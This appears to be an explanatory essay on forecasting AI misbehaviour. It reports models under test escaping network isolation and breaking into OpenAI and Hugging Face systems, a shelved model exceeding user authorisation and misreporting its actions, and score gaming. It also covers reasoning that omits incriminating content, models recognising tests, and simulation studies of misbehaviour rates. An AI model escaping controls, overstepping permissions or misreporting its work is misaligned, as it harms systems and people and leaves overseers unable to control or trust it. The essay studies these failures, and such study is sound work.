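In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with reduced safeguards, the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an unreleased research model and describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

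The models needed a lot of skill to do this, and people may well have been unable to foresee the particular steps. But skill doesn't explain why they did it. A human security expert taking the same test would have known to stay inside it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the models had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". They seem to have been trying to do well on the evaluation, but OpenAI wanted them to do so within limits.

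Once we know that goal, the result is much less surprising. METR had reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol looked for ways around the rules of its tests, and we could expect a more capable model with the same habit to find bigger ones. Predicting an outcome requires knowing the goal, and OpenAI's staff were wrong about it.

They also had evidence that could have corrected them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment (how well a system's aims match what people intend) as much as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, so the surprise was partly a human mistake. What happened in those earlier weeks is hard to check independently,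 because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

In September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what users had authorised without asking, and hadn't always reported accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's original report didn't name.

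An unintended goal is again the most likely explanation for the overstepping. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A system that puts too much weight on finishing a task will tend to treat a missing permission as another obstacle. The inaccurate reports are harder to classify, because the model may have been trying to look successful or may have lost track of what it had done.

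Some overstepping is a simple mistake. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction to security notifications too and switched them off, as a careless new employee could also have done.

Researchers can try to distinguish an unintended goal from an error by repeating the task many times, as Hägele and colleagues did. An agent that breaks a restriction whenever it blocks the task probably has the wrong goal, while one that does so occasionally and for no clear reason is probably making mistakes. The test isn't conclusive, because an agent with a false belief will also make the same mistake every time. The public reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't include how often it broke restrictions, so outsiders can't apply the test.

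Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this may be getting less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

### Knowing the rate but not the case

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure is one side's allegation, but if it is roughly right, people had good reason to expect more incidents, though not to predict when or where they would happen.

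For ordinary chatbot use, OpenAI has tried to estimate such rates before releasing a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an existing model and replaced the last reply with one written by the new model. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited content or deceiving the user about its use of tools. After each release, the researchers measured how often the new model did these things in actual use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

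Most of the estimates were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For prohibited content alone, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training score that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They blame differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and calculate that with perfect simulation their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If they are right, the error was an engineering problem and not a sign that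 the model was too clever to predict.

Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, and gave a better estimate than the simulation for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation was most useful for the 11 kinds whose rates had changed a lot, where it gave the better estimate for eight.

Even with a perfect estimate, OpenAI wouldn't have known which 35 replies in 100,000 would be bad. Insurers likewise don't know whose house will burn, but they can still set a sensible price as long as no single fire is big enough to ruin them.

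The July breach was a rare, severe event, and nobody could have foreseen it from Williams and colleagues' estimates, which were based on single chatbot replies. In a separate experiment, they simulated agents working with tools inside OpenAI and thought the approach showed promise. OpenAI has since run a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulated tests. An average over ordinary work won't reveal when a model that behaves better on that work behaves worse in an unusual situation.

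Rare failures are also hard to rule out by counting. If a failure never happens in *N* independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*N*. A failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still happen as often as once in 18,000. OpenAI now uses other AI agents to search for rare failures by changing a task repeatedly until the model misbehaves. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it.

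All these estimates assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect such models to behave better when tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests remained informative. But more capable models are better at spotting artificial details, and OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. If this continues, greater ability could make developers' forecasts worse by making their tests less reliable, even where people could easily understand what the model did.
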